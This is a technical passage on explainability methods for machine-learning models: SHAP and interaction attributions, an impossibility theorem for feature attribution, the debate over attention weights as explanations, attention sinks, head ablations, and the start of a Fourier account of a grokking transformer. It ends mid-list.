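SHAP values don't distinguish f from g because they divide the x₁x₂ term between the two features. One fix is to report that term separately. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) defines n-Shapley values, which assign a number to every group of up to n features. When n = 1, these are the ordinary Shapley values. When n = 2, each pair gets a number for its interaction, and the single-feature values no longer include a share of it. At (1, 1), the 2-Shapley values of f are 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair, while those of g are ½ for each feature and 0 for the pair, so explaining this one input is enough to distinguish the two functions.

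When n equals the number of features M, every group has its own number and nothing remains to be shared out. The number for a pair is then

v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

and larger groups follow the same pattern of alternating signs. For independent, evenly distributed ±1 features, these numbers are the terms of the Fourier expansion at the input in question. The reader knows the input and can divide out its signs, which leaves the coefficients. So in this special case a complete explanation of a single input determines the whole function. The price is its length. With 20 features, the single features and pairs come to 210 numbers, and the complete explanation has more than a million.

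Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the equal split holds even when features are dependent. For both observational and interventional SHAP, a feature's value is its own component plus half of each pair component it belongs to, a third of each triple component, and so on. With dependent features the components are no longer Fourier terms, but a reader still cannot tell from one set of SHAP values whether the prediction came from separate effects or from interactions.

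Bordt and von Luxburg also identify models that SHAP values describe much better. A generalised additive model is a sum of curves, one per feature, with no interactions. In such a model, a feature's interventional SHAP value depends only on that feature, even if the features are correlated, and it matches the feature's curve exactly, up to a constant. They trained such a model on American travel data, ran KernelSHAP with default settings, and found that the SHAP values for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's own curve. In general, n-Shapley values recover any model whose interactions involve at most n features. For observational values, the same guarantee requires independent features.

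A user who relies on this has to know that the model has no interactions beyond order n, and SHAP values at one input provide no evidence of that. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the interactions in standard classifiers and found large differences. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a case by looking up the most similar training examples, often relied on interactions among many features. More interaction did not reliably mean more accuracy, and the nearest-neighbour classifier tended to be less accurate than the additive model. Bordt and von Luxburg add that a nearest-neighbour classifier can easily be explained by showing the neighbours instead. An explanation in terms of feature interactions can therefore be long even when the classifier follows a simple procedure.

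High-order interactions are also hard to estimate. Each estimate combines many values of v, and each v is an average over sampled data, so the errors add up. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, which consist only of one interaction among k features. With enough samples, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely, but with up to a million samples they could only detect a seven-way interaction, not measure it. When there were too few samples, the estimates showed lower-order effects that the function did not have.

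### Searching for the few interactions that matter

A 300-word film review contains about 45,000 pairs of words and 4.5 million triples, and all its possible groups of words are too many to list. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them by assuming that, for any one text, only a few groups of words, all small, have much effect on a language model's output.

Their method uses a Fourier expansion, but of a different function. It takes one input, hides some of its words behind a placeholder, and treats the model's output as a function of which words remain visible. The coefficients therefore describe how the model responds to gaps in this text, and a different text has different coefficients. The same model can look quite unlike itself in the two expansions. For f = x₁x₂, the expansion over inputs has one term. If we explain the input (1, 1) and average over hidden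 features as before, the output is 1 when both features are visible and 0 otherwise, and the expansion over masks has four:

| Group of features | Coefficient for f | Coefficient for g |
|---|---|---|
| none | ¼ | ½ |
| x₁ | −¼ | −¼ |
| x₂ | −¼ | −¼ |
| x₁ and x₂ | ¼ | 0 |

The minus signs come from the convention that a visible feature counts as −1. The functions have the same coefficients for groups of size one but different coefficients for groups of size zero and two. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves that Shapley values depend only on the coefficients of groups with an odd number of members, so the other coefficients can change without affecting any SHAP value. With three or more features, SHAP values also lose some of the information in the odd-sized groups, because M features give 2^(M−1) such coefficients but only M SHAP values.

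Fumagalli and colleagues used the result to build an estimator, OddSHAP, that ignores the even part. With about 100 model runs per feature, it had the best average rank of eleven methods on eight data sets. OddSHAP lets SHAP values be estimated with less computation, but it doesn't restore the information they leave out. *ProxySPEX* attempts to restore it.

*ProxySPEX* builds on an earlier method, SPEX, which uses signal-processing techniques to recover the large coefficients but needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of up to five features in a text with 100 features. Butler and colleagues noticed that the important interactions tend to be hierarchical, meaning that if a group of three words matters, so do the smaller groups inside it. In 20 examples each of sentiment analysis and image captioning, removing one feature from a top interaction left another top interaction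 more than 80% of the time. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, are good at learning functions with this property. *ProxySPEX* therefore runs the model on a few thousand random masks, fits boosted trees to the outputs, computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. In the tests, about 200 coefficients did as well as the full set.

Butler and colleagues measured faithfulness only in the model's outputs, using R², the share of the variation in the output that an explanation predicts on masks they did not use to fit it. On four data sets of texts and images, *ProxySPEX* was roughly 15 to 25% more faithful than a lasso that gives each feature one number, and it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs.

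SHAP does worse than the lasso on this measure. Butler and colleagues cite earlier tests in which its R² was below zero, so a constant guess would have predicted the outputs better. This can happen even with a product of three features. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), each SHAP value is ⅓, so adding the values of the visible features gives a predicted output of ⅓ with one feature visible and ⅔ with two. The true output is 0 in both cases. Guessing ⅛ for every mask gives about half the squared error. However, the lasso has an advantage in this comparison because it is fitted to predict masked outputs, which SHAP values are not meant to do.

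*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how measuring interactions can help. The researchers rewrote the trolley problem, a standard moral dilemma, so that it had a clear right answer, but GPT-4o mini answered correctly only 8% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to individual occurrences of the word "trolley", yet replacing the word with "tram" or "streetcar" hardly changed the results. SPEX found a strong interaction among two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four with synonyms, the failure rate fell to nearly zero. This intervention on the prompt confirms that the four words together affect the answer. The comparison would be stronger with a control in which four other words changed, because any larger edit makes the prompt look less like the familiar dilemma.

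The method can also treat parts of a network as features. Butler and colleagues applied it to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the components that compute its attention maps, using multiple-choice questions about American history. They set the output of some heads to zero and measured the accuracy. The reduced model was more accurate when they used *ProxySPEX* to choose which heads to keep than when they used the lasso or the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in the deeper layers. This is evidence about the mechanism, but it comes only from setting outputs to zero, and other neutral values might give different interactions.

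All of these results describe the boosted trees directly and the language model only as far as the trees imitate it. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the interactions may not represent the model if the trees fit it badly, and that trees do worse when interactions are not hierarchical. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for the difference between the trees and the model. Its method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than *ProxySPEX* across 54 data sets. The correction helps most for single features and pairs. For larger groups it can make the estimates worse, because its random error can grow with a power of the number of features. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for problems with fewer than 30 features.

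The interactions that SHAP leaves out can be put back, but each one adds to what the reader has to understand. A list of 200 signed coefficients for groups of words describes the model's responses more completely than a row of SHAP values, but is far harder to take in. Butler and colleagues concede this, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (November 2026) still found that complex interactions between words were difficult for researchers to interpret and did not match existing knowledge.

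### The impossibility theorem

The pair f and g might be an unlucky coincidence that a better way of dividing credit would avoid. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, prove that no better division exists within a large family of methods. The theorem concerns local behaviour, meaning what the model does when one feature moves a little from its present value, and it covers every method with two properties:

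- Completeness: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline distribution. This is the efficiency axiom under another name.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, the attribution of a feature is what it would be if its own function were the entire model.

SHAP has both, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a path from a baseline to the input. The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough that, for any model in it, others behave the same near the input but differently further away. Being able to add two straight pieces to the function outside that neighbourhood is enough, and neural networks meet this condition easily.

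Suppose that someone looks at the attributions and has to decide between two hypotheses about local behaviour, for example that the output falls as the feature rises, or that it rises. The specificity of the decision rule is its chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and the sensitivity is its chance when the second is true, each in the worst case over the models in the class. The theorem states that

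specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A rule that ignores the attributions and outputs "rises" with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, which already sum to 1. So in the worst case, using the attributions is no better than guessing.

The simplest example has one feature, a baseline that is uniform between −1 and 1, and the input x = 0. For both f(x) = x and f(x) = −x, the prediction and the average prediction are 0, so by completeness the attribution is 0. Every complete method therefore gives the same attribution to a function that rises at this point and one that falls.

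The proof generalizes this. By completeness, the attribution in a one-feature model is f(x) minus the average of f, and the average depends on parts of the function far from x. If f(x) = x up to x = 0.1 and f then continues as a straight line with slope s, the average is 0.2025·(s − 1), so the attribution at 0 is 0.2025·(1 − s). This is 0 when s = 1, about −2 when s = 11, and about 2 when s = −9, although f is the same near 0 in all three cases. Since a suitable slope can produce any attribution, a function that rises at 0 and one that falls there can always be given the same attribution. Linearity extends the argument to many features, using models that are sums of one-feature functions. A decision rule based only on the attributions must return "rises" with the same probability p for both models, so it is right with probability p for the rising one and 1 − p for the falling one.

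### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about the worst case, and a trained network is not chosen to be the worst case. Still, the proof needs only the simple functions x and −x and a modified function with a single bend. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) misjudges this when it treats the theorem as the unsurprising statement that a linear summary cannot capture a highly non-linear model with many pieces. The paper also proves that attributions for single features fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, which strengthens the case against them.

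SHAP values can fail to indicate a model's local behaviour even outside the worst case. Consider functions of the form ax + bx², all with the same baseline. At x = 0 the attribution is −b/3 and the slope is a. If nothing ties a to b, the attribution contains no information about the slope in any of these models, typical or not. At x = ½ the attribution is a/2 − b/12 and the slope is a + b. These have the same sign when b is small compared with a, and the attribution is then a good guide. So SHAP values can reveal local behaviour when the model is nearly linear and the input is some way from the average, but the user needs a reason beyond the attribution itself to believe that these conditions hold. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for models drawn from a distribution, but its relevance depends on how closely that distribution resembles the models that training produces.

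Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on trained neural networks, using two practical questions. The first was recourse, meaning whether changing a feature would move the prediction in the direction a person wants. The second was whether the model was sensitive to a feature at all, which matters to anyone looking for spurious features, which a model should not rely on. For both questions, answers based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to random guessing. The methods can therefore fail on trained networks as well as on functions designed to make them fail, although other data and networks could well give milder results.

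The gradient, which is the slope of the output in each feature, can succeed where the complete methods fail. It is 1 for the function x and −1 for −x. The theorem does not apply to it because gradients are not complete. They do not add up to the difference between the prediction and an average, and they do not depend on what the model does elsewhere. The gradient gives the right direction for changes small enough that the function is nearly straight, but it can also fail over longer distances. The function x − 10x³ has slope 1 at x = 0, but its value falls from 0 there to −0.75 at x = 0.5.

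People cite completeness as a reason to use SHAP, so the theorem puts users in an awkward position. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) responds by dropping completeness as too restrictive and keeping only linearity. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, keep Shapley's formula but use it to divide a different quantity. They perturb the features slightly around the input and measure how much the variance of the output falls when each feature is held fixed, so the model's behaviour far from the input has little influence. But for a linear model, the size of a feature's attribution is the square of its coefficient times the variance of the perturbation. Squaring removes the sign, so the functions x and −x still get the same attribution. *VARSHAP* can help show whether a feature matters near this input, but someone who wants to know which way to change the feature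 needs another method.

A defender of SHAP can fairly object that the theorem tests SHAP on a question the method does not address. SHAP compares a prediction with an average over the whole population, and Bordt and von Luxburg stress that Shapley values do not depend on the neighbourhood of the input. For some decisions the population is the right comparison, as it was when Chen and colleagues reset loan applicants' features to the population mean. But a rejected applicant who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help is asking how the prediction changes near their own input. A bar labelled "income" does not show whether it describes that change or the comparison with the population.

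Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding on a specific question, then running the model on inputs that test it. To find out whether a higher income would help, one can run the model with several higher incomes and look at the outputs. They show that these repeated runs can outperform more elaborate attribution methods. One extra run at x = 0.1 is enough to distinguish x from −x. For x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2, one run at (−1, 1) gives −1 for the first function and 0 for the second. Testing is harder when nobody knows which features to change together, because the number of combinations doubles with every added feature. A search then needs an assumption, such as the sparsity that *ProxySPEX* relies on.

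## Attention weights as part of the computation and as an explanation

SHAP values come from running a model on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs, whereas the model itself computes attention weights as it produces each output. An attention map therefore records part of the model's computation and does not depend on a value function or background data. But the model multiplies the attention weights by value vectors, which the map leaves out.

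### How attention works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer updates the vector at one position with information from the vectors at other positions. It first multiplies each vector e_t by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

q_t = W_q e_t, k_t = W_k e_t, v_t = W_v e_t

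To update a position with query q, the layer takes the dot product of q with every key, which gives each position a score. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, to keep them in a moderate range. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

α_t = exp(q·k_t/√d) / Σ_u exp(q·k_u/√d)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The output for this position is the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σ_t α_t v_t. An attention map shows the weights for every pair of positions, but not the value vectors. Since W_v has its own trained parameters, a token with a large weight can have a small value vector.

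Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, run several of these computations in parallel. Each computation, called a head, has its own matrices, and another trained matrix combines the heads' results. The layer adds the combined result to the vector already at the position, so the old information has a direct path past the layer. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its own result, and the next layer repeats the procedure. Sawant and Krejčí describe each head as a query-key circuit, which determines where information comes from, and an output-value circuit, which determines what information the head moves.

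### Weight and contribution

Suppose that a head attends to two tokens, with scores of about 2.2 and 0, and that values are single numbers. The exponentials are 9 and 1, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If the values are 0 and 5, the output is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

The whole output comes from the token with a weight of 0.1, but a heat map would highlight the other one.

The first token still affects the output. If we delete it, the softmax gives all the weight to the second token, and the output rises from 0.5 to 5. The first token adds nothing to the sum, but its presence reduces the second token's weight. A token's contribution to the sum (here 0) is therefore different from the effect of deleting it (here an increase of 4.5), and the attention weight of 0.9 does not measure either one.

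Different weights can also produce the same output. If three tokens have values of 2, 2 and −1, the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.7, and so do 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, because moving weight between tokens with equal values does not change the output. This can also happen when all the values differ. With values of 0, 1 and 2, the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give 1, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove that many different sets of attention weights can normally produce the same output when a text is long. If value vectors have d entries, a new set of weights has to satisfy d equations to leave the output unchanged, and one more to add up to 1. When there are more than d + 1 tokens, infinitely many sets of weights generally satisfy all these equations. In BERT, a widely studied language model from 2018, d is 64, so this applies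 to texts of 66 tokens or more.

Brunner and colleagues also split the weights into a part that affects the output, which they call effective attention, and a part that cancels out. BERT's raw attention maps peak in the middle layers on the marker that separates sentences, but effective attention does not. Effective attention can be negative, so its values are no longer shares of a whole. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that is unique and whose weights still sum to one, like a probability distribution.

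One objection to the proof is that it allows weights that the head could never have produced. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts alternative weights only if the head could compute them from its own queries and keys. Either way, the proof shows only that the output did not require the weights the head actually used. Those weights are not uncertain, since anyone with access to the model can read them.

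### Jain and Wallace's experiments

Researchers had often presented attention maps as explanations of a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether the maps do explain them. The models were small by today's standards. Each had a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, followed by one attention layer. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding diagnoses in hospital records, answering questions about a text and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

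Jain and Wallace first ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two measures of each word's effect: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in the output when they left the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

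| Data | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (negative) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (baseball) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Anaemia records (acute) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means the two rankings agree on roughly 69% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The last column comes from a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its much higher correlations suggest that much of the disagreement between the rankings comes from the LSTM, which combines information from different words before the attention layer.

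It is unclear how high these correlations should be. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not the ground truth, and that many irrelevant words could add noise to τ. But the same noise should also have affected the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was considerably higher on average.

They then kept the LSTM's states fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though one word had held most of the weight. In a negative film review where the map highlighted "waste", the median change was 0.006.

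Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which reaches its maximum of 0.69 when two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. For many texts in every data set, they found weights with a divergence close to this maximum. The main exception was hospital records that the model classified as diabetic. The diagnosis in such records probably depends on a few words, and moving the weight away from them changed the output.

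The shuffling experiment intervenes on the attention weights, so its evidence is causal. It shows that, with the LSTM's states held fixed, changing which of them get the weight often hardly changes the output. We would expect this if the LSTM had spread much the same information over many positions, as in the example with equal values.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute what the alternative weights prove. A trained model's attention weights come from a component that learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace replaced these weights directly, separately for each text, so they did not show that any model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention can provide one of several possible explanations, so finding a second does not make the first false.

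They ran four tests of their own on the same kind of model. In one, they checked whether the tasks needed attention at all by making all weights equal and comparing F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. On the baseball and hockey posts, F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, and they dropped that data set as a poor test case. This result weakens the most striking row of the table above, where τ was 0.08. It does not explain the modest correlations for film reviews and anaemia records, where equal weights lowered F1 more.

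A second test compared the attention weights of eight ordinary models that differed only in their random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed greatly between models, so it is less remarkable that a deliberate search could find different ones. For short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the weights were surprisingly stable.

They then trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions while moving their attention weights away from the original ones, so the alternative weights came from a consistent model, as they had required. For the same change in weights, these models imitated the original less accurately than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. Still, on full-length film reviews from IMDb, one model's attention weights had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original's, close to the maximum, and its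 F1 was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original.

The last test asked whether the weights contain information about words that a different model can use. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that sees each word without its context, and imposed attention weights on it from various sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
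| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary. On the two film-review data sets, the network performed worse with weights from the models trained to differ from the LSTM than with equal weights.

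The IMDb model with a divergence of 0.615 classified reviews as well as the original did, but the simple network performed badly when given its weights. This is probably because the model's LSTM carries the review's sentiment to whichever positions get the weight. If so, its attention map correctly shows which states the model reads but gives little information about which words matter. Like the two programs for x₁² − x₂², this model and the original compute nearly the same function on these data by different mechanisms.

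Jain and Wallace are right that a model's predictions do not determine its attention map. Wiegreffe and Pinter correctly reply that this does not make the map false, since two models can make the same predictions and each have its own true map. They conclude that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether people want a plausible account or one that is faithful to the model. Anyone who wants a faithful account needs evidence beyond the map before treating a weight as a word's importance.

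### Attention compared with gradients and LIME

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, replaced experiments with formulas for a model small enough to analyse exactly. It has one attention layer with several heads, followed by a linear output layer W_ℓ, and it classifies a text as positive or negative. With a single head, the gradient of its output with respect to the vector of token t is

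α_t W_vᵀW_ℓᵀ + (α_t/√d) · W_ℓ(v_t − Σ_s α_s v_s) · W_kᵀq

The first term is the effect of changing the token's value, and the second is the effect of changing its key, which changes its weight. Both are proportional to α_t, which helps explain why attention and gradients agree to some extent. But the factors that multiply α_t can be large, small or negative. An attention weight is always positive, so it cannot show whether a token raised or lowered the output.

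The second term also accounts for the odd behaviour of the token with value zero. If we raise a token's score slightly, the output changes at the rate α_t(v_t − output). For the tokens with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and an output of 0.5, the rates are

0.9 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.45
0.1 × (5 − 0.5) = 0.45

One weight is nine times the other, but the effects are equal in size and opposite in sign.

LIME, which perturbs a text by hiding random words behind a placeholder, measures something else again. For long documents and a single head, its fitted coefficient for the word at position t is approximately

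(3/2) · W_ℓ(α_t v_t − α_{h,t} v_{h,t})

where h marks the weight and value that the placeholder would have at that position. LIME thus measures weight times value as the output layer sees it, compared with the placeholder. If W_ℓv_t = 0, the weight α_t has no influence on the coefficient however large it is. Lopardo and colleagues count this in LIME's favour, since the model itself discards the token at that point.

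A sentiment model that reads "attention based explanations are popular but questionable" illustrates how attention weights can differ from gradient and LIME scores. The average and the maximum of the attention weights over the heads both rank "popular" first. None of the five gradient and LIME scores ranks it first, and two of them also show that "questionable" pushes the prediction towards negative.

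The model has no feed-forward networks and no path around the attention layer, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that their approximations could get worse over many layers. The theorem about LIME also assumes that the exponentials of the scores stay between two fixed positive bounds as documents get longer. Under this assumption, no single token can keep a large share of the weight in a long text, but in many recent language models a single token does.

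### Tokens that draw weight but carry little

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, almost 80% of the attention goes to the marker that opens the text. Models of this kind let each position use only itself and earlier positions, so the marker's vector is the same whatever text follows and contains nothing about the prompt.

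Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines them as tokens that receive very large weights but carry very little content. They include first tokens, punctuation and words with little meaning. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens, which makes this token close to the example with a weight of 0.9 and a value of zero.

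A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, shows how a sink is useful. Barbero and colleagues found that when the previous token is an apostrophe, the head puts its weight on that token, which has the largest value vector in the text they plotted. Otherwise it puts its weight on the opening marker, which has the smallest. The weights must add up to 1, so they can't all be zero when the head has nothing to contribute, but placing them on a token with a tiny value vector leaves the position almost unchanged.

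Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also keep a deep model from mixing its tokens too much. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model's internal vectors if they had removed the opening marker. They expected larger models to need stronger sinks. In the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, 46% of heads give the marker more than 80% of their weight on average, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. This fits the theory, though the three models differ in more than size.

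A model can depend heavily on a sink token even when that token contributes almost nothing to the weighted sum. Barbero and colleagues trained small models (about 120 million parameters) on texts that always began with the marker. When they removed it, the models' loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Part of the increase may come from the unfamiliar input, because models trained without a fixed marker did just as well without one and used whatever token came first as their sink.

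Some sinks do contribute to the sum. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a large value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions, and the map alone does not distinguish it from a sink that contributes little. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy* (2026) found, in models that handle several kinds of media, that even the small value vectors of sinks have structure and that adding information to sink tokens improved results. Sinks can also occur after the start of a text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes others that appear in the middle layers of reasoning models with 14 to 32 billion parameters.

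### Interventions on heads and weights

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models perform as well without the heads that give most of their weight to a sink. They studied 14 open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. They scored every head in twelve ways, set the outputs of the heads that looked inactive to zero, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

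Choosing heads by their attention weight on the first token made it possible to switch off an average of 4.61% of them while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Using the best of the other scores for each model raised the average to 12.18%. The size of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer, which reflects both weights and values, was most often the best score. In one OLMo 2 model, it allowed 19.54% of heads to be switched off, compared with 1.46% for the first-token score.

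The comparison of averages somewhat favors the alternatives, because it uses the best of eleven scores for each model, and the first-token score was best for three models. This advantage is too small to explain the gaps in the OLMo 2 family. A head can look inactive in its attention map even though its output matters, or look active when its output is close to zero.

These results show which heads a model can do without on one test, not which heads it uses. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, explain that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, while removing both may have a large one. Later components can also make up for a missing head. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes between the head and the token, because a model may be able to work without some of the heads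 that attend to the opening marker even if it cannot work without the marker.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention weights in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama 3.2 models by adding a constant to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax. This raised the weight on these tokens by 16 to 24%, but GPT-2 and the smaller Llama did not improve significantly. In OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances and losses at long ones roughly cancelled out. The larger Llama got worse, though this result rests on only two runs.

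Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does rather than driving it, but their intervention is too mild to establish that. It raised the average weight in OPT-1.3B by 16%, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and they confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens.

In another, more informative experiment, they hid a fact among three similar ones and measured how often the model ranked the right name above the other three. As the distance to the fact grew from 10 to 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B's success rate rose from 36% to 84%, although its average attention falls steeply over that range. The longer texts also put more space between the competing facts, which may have made the task easier, but average attention was still a poor guide to performance.

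Attention weights can nevertheless help predict effects if someone first finds out which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, wanted to know which parts of a text influence a language model's answer, where influence means that removing the part makes the answer less probable. Averaging the weights over all heads was quite inaccurate for some models. Their method, AT2, therefore gives each head h a coefficient θ_h of its own:

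score = Σ_h θ_h · (weight that head h gives to this part of the text)

AT2 learns the coefficients once for each model, by removing random parts of many training texts and recording how the probability of the answer changes. For a new text, it needs only the attention weights, which the model computes anyway. It did about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every text, with a fraction of the computation.

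In one example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered a question about field goals in a report on an American football game. One attention head put large weights on the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others gave more weight to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to regions of an image, with a separate feature for every head.

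AT2 still infers influence from attention weights that are only correlated with it, as someone does when reading a heat map by eye. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how well the inference works. It depends on coefficients that come from ablations and do not appear in any attention map.

### What an attention map states

An attention map can show the most a head could have taken from a position, provided that the reader also knows how long the value vectors are. A token with weight α and a value vector of length L contributes a vector of length αL to the head's sum. If no value vector in the text is longer than 10, a token with a weight of 0.001 contributes a vector no longer than 0.01. A large weight allows a large contribution but does not guarantee one, because the value vector may be short.

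The limit applies only to one head in one layer. The same information may still arrive through another head, or through a third position in a later layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 heads, so even a short prompt produces too many maps to inspect individually, and averaging them hides the differences between heads that AT2 depends on.

The labels on an attention map also become less accurate in later layers, where each position's vector already mixes information from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much each input token contributes to BERT's internal vectors. The share from the token at the vector's own position fell steadily from layer to layer, although it usually remained the largest. A row labelled "waste" in a late layer therefore describes a vector that is only partly about that word.

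An attention map may also show no trace of the structure a model has learned. Lopardo and colleagues cite work by Wen and others on transformers trained to recognise correctly nested brackets. Training can lead to very different solutions, and a single layer's attention pattern can be almost random even in a model that follows the nesting rule with high accuracy.

An attention map shows where a head could have taken information from. To find out what information the head carried, an analyst has to examine the value vectors and the matrix that writes the head's output back into the model. To find out whether that information mattered, the analyst has to intervene, for example by replacing the head's output and running the rest of the model again.

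## Fourier analysis that recovers a network's algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and used a Fourier transform to help reconstruct its algorithm. The network adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and keeps the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers traced what information the attention layer moves, worked out what the next layer does with it, and checked by intervening on the network that this information matters.

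The network has one attention layer with four heads, followed by a feed-forward layer of 512 neurons. It takes a, b and an equals sign as input, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and predicts the one with the highest score. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to learn to add the unseen pairs, a delayed success that researchers call grokking. A network that gets unseen pairs right must be following some rule, but its answers are not enough to identify the rule.

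### Waves on a circle of remainders

The numbers 0 to 112 form a circle, because 112 + 1 brings us back to 0. The discrete Fourier transform writes any function on this circle as a sum of waves:

g(x) = m + Σ_k [A_k cos(ω_k x) + B_k sin(ω_k x)], with ω_k = 2πk/113

Here m is the average of g, and the frequency k is the number of complete cycles the wave makes as x goes once around the circle. The sum runs from k = 1 to 56. Higher frequencies add nothing because, at whole numbers, the cosines for k and 113 − k are identical and the sines differ only in sign. The 56 sines, 56 cosines and one constant give 113 patterns for 113 values, so every function has exactly one expansion.

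The coefficient A_k is twice the average of g(x)·cos(ω_k x), and B_k is the same with the sine. This works because the patterns are orthogonal, as were the products of ±1 features in the discussion of SHAP. Those products are the patterns of the same transform for modulus 2, where the only wave is cos(πx), which is 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 1. For a quantity that depends on both a and b, such as a neuron's activity, the patterns are products of a wave in a and a wave in b.

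### The algorithm

Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network adds by rotation, at a handful of frequencies. For each frequency ω it goes through these steps:

1. It turns a into the pair cos(ωa), sin(ωa), which is a point on a circle at the angle ωa. It does the same for b.
2. It combines the two points using the identities

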